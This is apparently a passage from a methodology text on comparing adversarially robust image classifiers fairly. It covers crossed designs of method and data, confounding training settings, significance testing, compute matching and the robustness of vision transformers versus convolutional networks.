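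Write $R(m,d)$ for the robust accuracy that method $m$ reaches with training set $d$. If a paper compares only $R(\text{new},\text{large})$ with $R(\text{old},\text{small})$, there are four ways to repair it:

| Design | Networks to add | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the baseline on the new data | $R(\text{old},\text{large})$ | The new method's lead on the large set |
| Remove the added data from the new method | $R(\text{new},\text{small})$ | Its lead on the small set |
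| Cross method with data | Both of these | Both leads, and the difference between them |
| Plot robustness against data size | Each method at several sizes | Where the lead grows, shrinks or reverses |

Retraining the baseline with the added data is the most direct check on a study's main result, but it can take as much compute as training the new network did. Retraining the new network without the added data usually takes less, but settings chosen for a large training set may work poorly on a small one. For example, a long training schedule that does no harm with 500,000 extra images can cause robust overfitting without them.

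Only the last two designs can test the claim about making better use of more data, which requires the interaction:

$$I=\big[R(\text{new},\text{large})-R(\text{old},\text{large})\big]-\big[R(\text{new},\text{small})-R(\text{old},\text{small})\big].$$

If $I$ is positive, the new method gains more from the added data than the old one does. If $I$ is zero, the new method may still be better, but by the same amount with or without the added data.

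Plotting robustness against data size also requires deciding how long to train each network. Bartoldson and colleagues used almost every image only once in training, so a network with 100 million images trained 20 times as long as one with 5 million. Their curves therefore show the combined effect of data size and training length. Wang and colleagues fixed the training length, which isolates the effect of data size but leaves many images in the largest datasets unused.

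### A crossed design, worked through

Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with three methods, with and without 500,000 external images. The methods were plain adversarial training, TRADES, and MART, whose loss treats the examples that the network already gets wrong differently from the rest. The last two rows and the last column of this table are differences between their results:

| | CIFAR-10 only | With external images | Gain from images |
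|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 50.80% | 58.41% | 7.61 |
| TRADES | 51.91% | 59.45% | 7.54 |
| MART | 51.93% | 58.25% | 6.32 |
| TRADES minus plain | 1.11 | 1.04 | −0.07 |
| MART minus plain | 1.13 | −0.16 | −1.29 |

A main effect is the effect of one factor averaged over all levels of the other. The main effect of the external images is 7.2 points. Relative to plain adversarial training, TRADES has a main effect of 1.1 points and MART 0.5. The interactions, in the bottom right corner, are −0.07 for TRADES and −1.29 for MART.

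The main effect is a good summary for TRADES, which helps about equally with and without the external images, but it doesn't describe MART's effect in either condition. MART ties with TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone and trails it by 1.2 points with the external images.

Comparing MART trained with external images to plain adversarial training without them would have shown an apparent gain of 7.45 points for MART. With the external images added to the baseline's training data, MART would have scored 0.16 points lower than the baseline. With the images removed from MART's training data instead, it would have scored 1.13 points higher. Both of these corrected comparisons are valid for the amount of data they use.

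The effects of other training choices in the same study also depended on whether external images were added. TRADES normally searches for adversarial examples that change the network's output probabilities as much as possible. Searching with the cross-entropy loss instead worked better on CIFAR-10 alone (52.76% against 51.91%) but worse with external images (58.98% against 59.45%). Weight averaging added 1.41 points without the external images and 0.73 with them. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern across 320 networks. With a million generated images added, the loss and weight averaging mattered less and network size mattered more. A plausible reason is that some of these techniques work by limiting overfitting, which added data already does to a large extent.

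The networks in the right-hand column of the crossed table also had the longer training and larger batches described earlier. This affects the measured gains from the images and the interactions, though not comparisons within a column. For example, MART might have lost its lead because of the longer training or larger batches.

The other weakness is that the figures for plain adversarial training are averages of ten runs, whereas each of the others comes from the better of two runs, chosen on separate validation images. This favours TRADES and MART, but probably only slightly. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, a later DeepMind paper, followed the same procedure and found that the rejected run was on average 0.12 points worse, so choosing the better run would add only about 0.06 points over picking one at random.

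### What else has to be equal

Within each column of a crossed table, several other things need to match.

- Images processed, and the batch size. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, raised the batch size of a WRN-34-10 from 128 to 512 and kept the number of epochs fixed. Accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack fell from 56.60% to 50.17%. Raising the learning rate in proportion brought it back to 55.49%.
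- Architecture, including details that leave the size or cost unchanged. Gowal and colleagues found that a WRN-46-15 took about as long to train as a WRN-28-20 but was 0.96 points more robust on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.66 points more robust with external images.
- Model selection. Each method needs the same rule for choosing the final checkpoint, applied to validation images outside the test set. The attack used for this choice matters too. One large MART network scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD and 60.63% under a stronger mixture, so a weak attack could easily pick the wrong checkpoint.
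- Tuning effort, meaning how many settings the researchers tried for each method.

Tuning effort is the hardest to check, because papers rarely list discarded settings. It can have as large an effect as a new method. Gowal and colleagues let the attacker in plain adversarial training change each colour value by up to 9.6/255, while still testing at 8/255. This reduced the lead of TRADES from 1.11 points to 0.10 on CIFAR-10 alone, and from 1.04 to 0.68 with external images. They mention that TRADES did not gain similarly from a larger training limit.

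Using identical settings for every method rules out accidental differences, but a shared setting can still suit one method better than another. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit for training and testing robust classifiers, implements all methods with one standard set of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) for "a clear and fair comparison". Even this toolkit has separate recipes for convolutional networks (90 epochs) and transformers (300 epochs).

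The best training settings also depend on data size. Bartoldson and colleagues searched for good settings at different dataset sizes and ended up with a learning rate of 0.3 for up to 10 million images and 0.1 for 300 million. Keeping either value throughout would have handicapped some of the networks. A fairer comparison would give every method the same search, with the same number of trials and the same validation images, and publish the settings found.

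### Two lessons about weak baselines

TRADES originally seemed to improve on the 2017 recipe for adversarial training by about ten points. Rice and colleagues then stopped the older method early and got 56.8% robust accuracy, slightly more than the 56.6% published for TRADES. The TRADES result also depended on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy dropped from a best of 55.9% to 49.4%. The original ten-point lead therefore came largely from stopping TRADES early but not the older method.

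"Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning" (Rice et al., 2020) concluded that early stopping could match the gains of virtually all then-recent improvements to adversarial training. The paper chose the best checkpoints on the test set, which makes the scores somewhat too high. This probably inflates both methods' scores by about the same amount, so it affects the comparison less than the scores themselves.

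Pang and colleagues noticed that TRADES already used early stopping, so early stopping alone couldn't explain why the older method had caught up. They compared the published code and found that Rice and colleagues had used a different weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the network's weights towards zero. Of the 21 methods whose settings Pang and colleagues list, nine used $2\times10^{-4}$, eight used $5\times10^{-4}$ and four used $1\times10^{-4}$. Training length ranged from 30 to 300 epochs.

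Raising weight decay alone from $1\times10^{-4}$ to $5\times10^{-4}$ increased a WRN-34-10's accuracy under 10-step PGD from 49.45% to 56.60%, and under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%. Clean accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, so anyone who tuned the baseline for clean accuracy would have missed the effect.

Four of their AutoAttack results form a crossed table of method and weight decay:

| | Weight decay $2\times10^{-4}$ | Weight decay $5\times10^{-4}$ |
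|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |

At equal weight decay, TRADES leads by 2.2 or 1.6 points, depending on the value used. If only TRADES had the better setting, its lead would be 5.1 points, and if only the baseline had it, TRADES would be 1.3 points worse. The second mismatch is much like the one in the comparison by Rice and colleagues. TRADES therefore probably does have a real advantage of one or two points, far less than the original ten. This is consistent with the 1.1-point lead that Gowal and colleagues found when they used early stopping for both methods.

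Copying a baseline's score from another paper is risky even when the published settings are complete. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a WRN-70-16 that a team at DeepMind had trained with a million generated images. They rebuilt the training code from the paper and the released software, checked it carefully, and got 59.92% instead of the published 63.58%. One visible difference is that they used the GELU activation function and the original used SiLU. This is unlikely to explain the whole 3.7-point gap, since replacing ReLU with SiLU had gained only about one point in the earlier DeepMind experiments. If they had added a new method worth two points to their own code and compared the result with the published score, the method would have appeared to make the model worse.

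### How large a difference is convincing?

Part of any difference between two scores is chance, and one of its two main sources is the choice of test images. The formula given earlier for small test sets, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, gives a standard error of half a percentage point for a true robust accuracy of 57% and 10,000 random test images. If two networks were tested on separate samples of this size, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 0.7 points.

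The other source is training, because a network's starting weights and the order of its training images are random. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* reports 54.44 ± 0.39% for ten WRN-28-10s trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The number after ± can be a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a confidence interval. The paper's checklist identifies it as a standard deviation, so a single run typically lands about 0.39 points from the average. The average of all ten is more precise, with a standard error of $0.39/\sqrt{10}\approx0.12$ points. If 0.39 had been the standard error, single runs would have varied by about 1.2 points.

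The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\times0.39\approx0.55$ points. Two equally good methods would differ by more than 1.1 points in about one comparison in twenty, so a difference below about one point between single runs is weak evidence that one method is better. With $n$ runs per method, the standard error of the difference falls to $0.39\sqrt{2/n}$. A difference of 0.4 points, typical of recent gains among top models, reaches twice its standard error only with at least eight runs of each method.

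The crossed table of losses does better, partly because its baseline is an average of ten runs. Those runs had spreads of 0.23 points on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.25 with external images. If these are also standard deviations and the other methods vary equally, TRADES's 1.11-point lead is about 4.6 standard errors. Under the same assumptions, the interaction for MART is 3.6 standard errors from zero, while the interaction for TRADES is only 0.2.

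Paired tests reduce this error when both networks face the same test images. Only the images on which they disagree help to rank them. Let $b$ be the number of images that only network B gets right under attack, and $c$ the number that only network A gets right. McNemar's test uses

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}},$$

which lies between about −2 and 2 in 95% of cases if the networks are equally robust.

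Suppose that A scores 57.0% and B scores 57.8%. If they disagree on 1,000 images, of which B classifies 540 correctly and A classifies 460 correctly, then $z=80/\sqrt{1{,}000}\approx2.5$. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Treating the scores as if they came from separate test sets would give $z\approx1.1$, which is little evidence of a difference. If the networks disagreed on 2,000 images, the same 0.8-point lead would give $z\approx1.8$. The two percentages are therefore not enough for this test, and authors who want to allow it need to publish the result for each image.

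A paired test on two networks can show that one is more robust than the other on images of a given kind, but it can't show that its training method is better, because another training run might reverse the order. To support a claim about the methods, researchers need to train several networks with each. More runs don't remove the uncertainty from the test images, so a claim about photographs in general has to account for variation in both the training runs and the test images.

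### Matching computation

Two networks that process the same number of images can still need very different amounts of computation. A training step with $K$ attack steps takes $K+1$ forward and backward passes through the network. If a backward pass costs twice as much as a forward pass, as Debenedetti and colleagues assume, the total is roughly

$$C\approx3F(K+1)M,$$

where $F$ is the number of operations in one forward pass for one image and $M$ is the number of images processed. With ten attack steps, this comes to 11 times the cost of normal training. Bartoldson and colleagues put the factor at nine, so such counts are only approximate.

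A forward pass through a WRN-28-10 takes $F = 10.5$ billion operations, so training on 20 million images with ten attack steps takes about $7\times10^{18}$ operations. A WRN-70-16 needs 77.6 billion operations per forward pass, 7.4 times as many, so the same computation would cover only 2.7 million images. The larger network therefore has the advantage when the number of images is matched, and the smaller one when computation is matched. If the architecture and the number of attack steps are the same, models trained on the same number of images also use nearly the same computation.

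Debenedetti and colleagues varied network size, loss, activation function, attack steps, training length and the use of generated images. They sorted the 320 resulting networks into 19 groups by training computation and fitted a curve to the most robust network in each group. On this curve, robust accuracy is proportional to computation raised to the power 0.01. At 60% robust accuracy, doubling the computation adds about 0.4 percentage points, and multiplying it by ten adds about 1.4. A new method that doubles the training computation and gains 0.4 points would be no better than using the same computation on existing methods.

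This yardstick is rough because the researchers trained each configuration only once, didn't count the computation needed to generate the images, and never used more than a million of them. The benefit of more computation also depends on the data. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, longer training raised robust accuracy with generated images and lowered it without them.

Researchers can also hold robustness constant and compare how much computation each model needs to reach it. Bartoldson and colleagues made both comparisons. They gained about a point over the previous best network with equal computation, and matched its robustness with 20% less. They also found that the best way to divide computation between network size and data depends on the quality of the generated images. The ideal network size grew as computation to the power 0.73 with their worst images, and to the power 0.56 with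 much better ones. So even at equal computation, a large network might beat a small one when the generated images are poor and lose to it when they are good.

### A comparison on equal generated images from 2026

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, from February 2026, tests a new training method on the same generated images as its baselines. The method uses the diffusion model a second time, after it has generated the images. During training, the program adds a little noise to each unaltered image, passes it through the frozen diffusion model and records the model's internal features, $h_{\text{diff}}$. The loss then becomes

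$$L = L_{\text{AT}}-\lambda\,\operatorname{sim}\big(g(h_{\text{cls}}),\,h_{\text{diff}}\big),$$

where $L_{\text{AT}}$ is the usual adversarial-training loss, $h_{\text{cls}}$ are the classifier's features for the attacked image, $g$ is a small network that translates between the two kinds of features, and sim measures their similarity. The classifier doesn't need the diffusion model or $g$ after training.

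The CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at 8/255 are below. ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer, and an epoch stands for 50,000 processed images.

| Generated images | Network | Epochs | Baseline | New method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-34-10 | 200 | 55.27% | 57.71 ± 0.20% | 2.44 |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 400 | 63.35% | 64.09 ± 0.04% | 0.74 |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 2,400 | 67.31% | 67.86 ± 0.03% | 0.55 |
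| 20 million | ViT-B/2 | 500 | 66.41% | 67.68 ± 0.06% | 1.27 |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 71.31% | 72.03 ± 0.18% | 0.72 |

The new method is ahead in every row, which supports the claim that it is better on the same data. The table doesn't show that it makes better use of more data, because the network changes between some rows. With more than a million images, the researchers also changed the method slightly, using diffusion features from two noise levels instead of one.

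The method takes only about 4% longer to train on CIFAR-10, so extra computation can't explain its gains. A baseline with a million images and twice the training reaches 63.96% robust accuracy, within 0.13 points of the new method, so at this data size the method improves robust accuracy about as much as doubling the training does. The method has a clearer lead over this baseline in clean accuracy (92.32% against 91.43%) and in accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks (69.19% against 66.72%), which weren't used to train either network.

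The evidence for the smallest gains is weaker than the ± values suggest. These values are standard deviations over three runs, which is too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, so a measured value of 0.04 is compatible with a true value of 0.25. Most of the CIFAR-10 baselines have no ± value because the researchers took them from the original papers or tested released checkpoints. Differences in code could therefore account for part of a half-point gain.

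The new method also has direct access to the generator during training, which the baseline lacks. On CIFAR-10 the generator is the same diffusion model that made the generated images, so it adds no new photographs. But the baseline learns from the generator only through its images, while the new method also learns from its internal features. The new method therefore has more information, even though the data is equal. For someone who already has the generator, this is a fair comparison of two ways to use it.

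Two further experiments examined what the extra access contributes. In the first, the researchers replaced the diffusion model with a classifier of the same design trained on equally noisy images. Robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, below the baseline, so guidance from a second network isn't enough on its own. In the second, they used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose image generator trained on outside data, and robust accuracy was 63.60%. Features learned from outside data therefore helped less than those of the diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10.

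The ImageNet experiments are better controlled, because they report repeated runs for the baselines too and test the method both with and without four million generated images. All the networks started from the same kind of pretrained checkpoint. The method improved both a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B, and a vision transformer, with or without the generated images, but adding the images didn't increase the gain for either network. ConvNeXt-B gained 2.37 points without them and 2.08 with them, a difference within the noise, while the transformer gained 1.33 points without them and 0.65 with them.

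## Are vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks when both are trained alike?

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so each unit in its early layers responds only to a small neighbourhood of pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and every layer combines information from all the patches using an operation called self-attention.

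Several papers in 2021 reported that transformers withstand attacks better than convolutional networks. They include *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues), *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues), and *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen). Their main tests used networks trained without adversarial examples, most of which other people had trained.

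| | Transformers | Convolutional networks | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | 22–304 million weights; the main ones pretrained on ImageNet-21k (14 million images) | 2–138 million weights; most trained on ImageNet alone, two pretrained on 100 and 940 million images | 40-step PGD and AutoAttack, 0.26/255 to 2.6/255 |
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | 86–307 million weights; 1.3, 13 or 300 million images | 23–965 million weights; the same three datasets | One gradient step, and 8-step PGD, at 1/255 |
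| Paul and Chen | 305 million weights; ImageNet-21k | 388 million weights; ImageNet-21k | PGD at 0.26/255 on 100 images |

### What the early results show

The largest gaps are in the first paper. Under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 0.26/255, a small transformer, ViT-S/16, had 48.1% robust accuracy and a ResNet-50 variant had 13.2%. The transformer's lead probably isn't explained by the fact that it was trained on more images. DeiT-S, a transformer trained on ImageNet alone, reached 30.2%, while the two convolutional networks pretrained on 100 and 940 million images reached only 6.5% and 8.1%.

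But the transformers' scores also depended heavily on how they were trained. Shao and colleagues tested three networks with essentially the same 87-million-weight architecture. The one trained with the DeiT recipe scored 20.4%, the one pretrained on ImageNet-21k scored 39.8%, and the one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights that still work well after small changes to them, scored 59.8%. These scores span 39 points, more than ViT-S/16's 26.5-point lead over the best convolutional network. Swin-S, a transformer that limits self-attention to small windows, scored only 7.9%.

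Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared models pretrained on the same data and found much less one-sided results. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, the transformers were more robust than ResNets of similar size. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, the ResNets did better against a single-step gradient attack and the transformers did better against PGD. Overall, they concluded that both kinds are equally vulnerable to PGD. Their PGD attack was fairly weak, since its eight steps, each an eighth of a brightness level, could only just reach the maximum allowed change to a pixel.

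Paul and Chen also matched the pretraining data, but their PGD test measured how fast the loss rose, not how many predicted labels changed. The transformer's loss rose more slowly, which is weak evidence of robustness because rescaling a network's raw scores changes its loss without changing any predicted label.

Two other papers from 2021 disagreed with each other. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, found transformers more robust than convolutional networks on 1,000 ImageNet images. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* tested six attacks and found individual transformers "just as vulnerable" as convolutional networks.

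### Matching size, data and training length

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, argued that earlier comparisons were unfair because the networks differed in size and training. They trained a ResNet-50 (25 million weights) and a DeiT-S (22 million) on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs, and the two reached almost equal clean accuracy (76.9% and 76.8%). Under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 0.26/255, the transformer's lead shrank to 4.3 points (22.1% against 17.8%). At the standard ImageNet limit of 4/255, both networks scored zero.

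The evidence suggests that some normally trained transformers are more robust than normally trained convolutional networks to changes of about a quarter of a brightness level, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. It doesn't show any useful robustness at the usual limits.

Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially at 4/255, using a one-step attack. DeiT-S failed to learn at first because its usual recipe heavily distorts and blends the training images, which made the attacked images too hard. They solved this by increasing the distortions gradually over the first ten epochs. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The "convolutional" recipe uses an older optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) and no heavy distortions.

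| Network | Recipe | Clean | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | Convolutional | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | Convolutional | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |
| DeiT-S | Convolutional | 59.9% | 31.9% | – |

The transformer's nine-point lead under AutoAttack disappeared when the researchers replaced the ResNet's ReLU activations with GELU, which transformers normally use. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, and GELU is a smooth version of it. A smooth function gives more informative gradients, which adversarial training needs to find its training examples.

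The paper describes this as applying transformers' training recipes to convolutional networks, but only the activation function carried over. The transformers' optimiser made the ResNet's adversarial training collapse, and heavy distortion of the training images made it unstable. The two networks that tied were therefore still trained with different optimisers and differently processed images. One could also call the activation function part of the architecture. The result is good evidence that self-attention isn't needed to reach this level of robustness, but it isn't a comparison of identically trained networks.

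Bai and colleagues found a similar effect with an attack that pastes up to four textured patches onto the picture. With normal training, DeiT-S scored 47.7% and ResNet-50 scored 19.7%. Training the ResNet with random distortions and with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised its score to 52.4%. CutMix resembles the attack, so the original gap came largely from how the networks were trained.

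### Why the transformer kept its lead on natural shifts

The same paper reached the opposite conclusion for natural distribution shifts, in which the test images differ from the training images without having been attacked. The tests were ImageNet-A (difficult photographs), ImageNet-C (images with blur, noise and other corruptions, scored by error) and Stylized-ImageNet (images with altered textures).

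| | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, full DeiT recipe | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

Bai and colleagues concluded that the transformer led mainly because of its self-attention architecture. By their own figures, training played a larger role than that suggests, since the best recipe closed 34% of the gap on ImageNet-A, 57% on ImageNet-C and 53% on Stylized-ImageNet. ImageNet-A is also biased against ResNets, because its creators selected photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

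The two findings can both be right. Robust accuracy after adversarial training depends on how well the training attack works, which a smooth activation function improves. Accuracy on unusual photographs depends more on which features the network has learned to use. The experiments also tested different changes. For natural shifts, the researchers varied the optimiser, learning-rate schedule and image distortions, but they didn't report trying GELU, the change that had closed the adversarial gap.

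Newer convolutional networks weakened the case for self-attention. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) changed several parts of the convolutional design, and the resulting networks outperformed transformers on natural shifts. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) tested ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows many transformer design choices but has no self-attention. They kept each family's usual training recipe and pretrained nearly all the networks on ImageNet-21k. On ImageNet-A, ConvNeXt-B scored 52.6%, compared with 49.7% for Swin-B and 24.2% for ViT-B/16, all with 86 to 88 million weights. At the next size up, Swin led ConvNeXt by 1.3 points. The main experiments included no adversarial attacks, so the paper's conclusion of "no clear winner" applies to natural shifts and to how well the networks estimate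 their uncertainty.

Preparing the test images differently had a larger effect than most differences between architectures. It raised the ImageNet-A accuracy of one older convolutional network in the same study from 27.1% to 53.1%.

### Adversarial training on ImageNet

In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) first adversarially trained XCiT-S12, a transformer variant with 26 million weights, using the standard transformer recipe. It scored 28.70% under AutoAttack at 4/255, well below the 35.51% of the convolutional ResNet-50 with GELU.

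They then looked for a better recipe, using smaller networks and 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to save computation. The new recipe drops the heavy image distortions, increases the attack's limit gradually at the start and penalises large weights more strongly. It raised XCiT-S12 to 41.78%, so the transformer went from 6.8 points behind the ResNet to 6.3 points ahead with the same architecture and training images.

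Convolutional networks regained the lead only when someone trained a newer one in the same way. With the light recipe, ConvNeXt-T reached 44.40%, XCiT-S12 41.78% and a plain ViT-S 37.88%. All three trained for 110 epochs with one attack step and need 4.5 to 4.8 billion operations per image, although ConvNeXt-T has the most weights (28.6 million, against 22.1 million for ViT-S). The gap between the two transformers (3.90 points) is larger than the gap between XCiT-S12 and ConvNeXt-T (2.62 points).

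Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, compared ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S under four recipes. Each recipe adds one change to the one before it. They also tried both networks with a "convolutional stem", a few small convolutional layers that replace the first step of cutting the image into patches. Robust accuracy at 4/255 was:

| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T with stem | ViT-S with stem |
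|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 31.8% | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Starting from a normally trained network | 41.6% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 44.3% |
| Heavy image distortions added | 46.5% | 39.2% | 47.5% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6% | 44.0% | 49.5% | 48.1% |

Both architectures get the same training in each row, but ConvNeXt's lead varies from 2.5 to 7.3 points without the stem. With the stem, ConvNeXt ranges from 3.5 points ahead to 2.1 points behind. Researchers who used only the second recipe and the stem would have concluded that transformers are more robust. Each score comes from 5,000 test images, so its standard error is about 0.7 points, too small to explain most of this variation.

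The stem also shows why results from normal training may not carry over to adversarial training. In tests by Shao and colleagues, putting convolutional layers in front of a normally trained transformer lowered its robust accuracy from 39.8% to 27.7%. But in adversarial training, a convolutional stem improved ViT-S under every recipe.

The starting networks had been trained normally on only ImageNet's usual training images, so they added no external data. Starting from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k gave no further benefit. The starting weights did require extra computation, which the epoch counts leave out. For example, the networks with stems had another 100 epochs of normal training. An epoch with two attack steps takes about three times as much computation as a normal one, so this training added about two thirds of the computation needed for 50 adversarial epochs. Both architectures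 with stems received it, but it makes comparisons with networks trained from scratch less even.

Among larger networks, with 87 to 89 million weights and 250 epochs of training, ConvNeXt-B with a stem reached 56.14% and ViT-B with a stem reached 54.66%. Singh and colleagues also list two networks that another team trained for 300 epochs with three attack steps. Of these, the transformer, Swin-B, scored 56.16% and ConvNeXt-B scored 55.82%. So when size and training are similar, the best networks of each kind score within about 1.5 points of each other, and which kind scores higher depends on the transformer chosen.

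The ranking changes for attacks that the networks weren't trained against. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, ViT-B with a stem scored 56.3% and ConvNeXt-B with a stem 49.1%. Under an $\ell_1$ attack, which limits the sum of all the changes, the scores were 32.1% and 23.3%. When Singh and colleagues re-tested the ResNet-50 and DeiT-S from the 2021 study, the two were within about a point of each other at 4/255, but under the $\ell_2$ attack DeiT-S scored 41.4% and ResNet-50 18.2%. Architecture isn't the only possible reason, since starting from a normally trained network raised ConvNeXt-T from 28.9% to 42.4% under the same attack.

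### Is it fair to give both architectures the same recipe?

Shao and colleagues used networks that their designers had tuned separately, because a shared training recipe "could be biased to some models". Pinto and colleagues criticized the 2021 comparison on similar grounds, because cutting DeiT's training from 300 epochs to 100 and removing some of its usual techniques made the transformer perform significantly worse.

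The adversarial results of Bai and colleagues support this objection. When both networks are trained with the convolutional recipe, the ResNet-50 with GELU beats DeiT-S by 8.4 points under PGD, but the ResNet may not train at all with the transformer recipe. In each case, using the same recipe for both networks favors the one it was designed for.

Giving each architecture its own recipe doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either, because the usual recipe may be far from the best one. XCiT-S12 scored 28.70% with its usual recipe, and a search for a better one raised that by 13 points. A fair comparison therefore also requires equal effort in tuning each network. Separate recipes can also make the training unequal again. The EasyRobust toolkit, for example, trains transformers for more than three times as many epochs as convolutional networks, so a difference between the two could come from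 the longer training.

A better approach is to train both architectures with several recipes, publish all the results and compare the best result for each. Singh and colleagues came close to this. Both architectures did best with the same recipe, the last one in the table, and ConvNeXt-T led by 1.4 points with the stem and 4.6 without it. This partly answers the objection, because the shared recipe wasn't a poor choice for either network. But they tried only four recipes, and ViT-S gained more than ConvNeXt-T from the longer training, so training even longer might narrow the gap further.

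Debenedetti and colleagues developed the light recipe on XCiT, so any bias should favour that transformer. ConvNeXt-T still scored 2.6 points higher, and a recipe tuned for ConvNeXt would probably have increased its lead.

### Comparisons from 2026

Generated images allow the two architectures to be compared with far more training data. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, the 2026 paper discussed earlier, the baseline ViT-B/2 transformer scored 71.31% on CIFAR-10 when trained with 50 million generated images. Wang and colleagues' convolutional WRN-70-16 scored 70.69% with the same number. Both networks processed about 100 million images during training.

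Two training runs of the same method can differ by as much as the transformer's 0.6-point lead, and the two networks were trained with different recipes. But the transformer has only about a third as many weights, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that transformers are unsuited to small images. In earlier CIFAR-10 experiments by Shao and colleagues, which used just 20 epochs and no generated images, an adversarially trained transformer only roughly matched a much smaller WRN-34-10, even though the transformer started from pretrained weights.

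The same 2026 paper also shows that a new training method can change the gap between architectures. On ImageNet, its method helped ConvNeXt-B more than it helped a vision transformer, so using it for both would shift the comparison by 1.0 to 1.4 points in ConvNeXt's favour. That is about as large as the gap between ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B in 2023.

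## How do authors report comparisons when the data cannot be made equal?

Retraining a rival network on the same images requires access to those images and enough computing power. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested classifiers trained on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, and others trained on a billion Instagram pictures collected by Facebook. Outsiders could run these networks on new test images but couldn't train a second network on the same data.

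Retraining on the same data can also be impractical when the data is public, because it can take too much computation. Some image-text models have learned from billions of web images, which already requires a lot of computation, and *Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels* (2022) reports that adversarial training takes nearly 10 to 40 times as long as ordinary training. The computation can be prohibitive even on CIFAR-10. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with provable robustness, the leading CIFAR-10 network took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train. That is over 140 times the computation for a WRN-28-10 that processes 20 million images.

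Authors who can't match the data can still disclose the difference, or try to correct for it statistically.

### What disclosure lets a reader conclude

Carmon and colleagues put the amount of training data in the names of their networks. RST(50K+500K) was trained by robust self-training on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and 500,000 external ones, and a baseline without the external images has "(50K)" in its name. Unlike a footnote, the name appears wherever the network's score is reported. However, it covers only the final training set, so it omits the million random images used to help select the 500,000.

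"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" includes a network pretrained on ImageNet in its main table, without a data size. In the text, the paper describes this network as "less directly comparable" because both its external data and its training method differ from those of the paper's own network. The caveat is right. Although the paper's self-trained network was more robust under the attacks used, the scores can't show whether self-training is better than pretraining, or whether 500,000 selected pictures help more than 1.3 million from ImageNet.

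Gowal and colleagues reported results separately for networks trained with and without external images. This makes readers less likely to credit a method with a gain that came from added data. The training images are only guaranteed to be the same among networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone, because external images can still differ between networks.

A statement that a study used no added data is most useful when the baseline obeys the same restriction. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, a doctoral dissertation, tests a new family of losses for adversarial training and states that "no generated data or extra data was used". The experiments copy the architectures and training procedure of Gowal and colleagues, and the baseline is TRADES in the same set-up. These are the CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack, with standard deviations over three runs:

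| Network | TRADES | New loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 55.19 ± 0.23% | 55.79 ± 0.06% | 0.60 |
| WRN-34-20 | 56.70 ± 0.14% | 57.41 ± 0.06% | 0.71 |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.05 ± 0.17% | 57.77 ± 0.08% | 0.72 |

The new loss probably gains more than half a point on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, since the results from all three networks agree. It is unclear whether it would still help with 50 million generated images.

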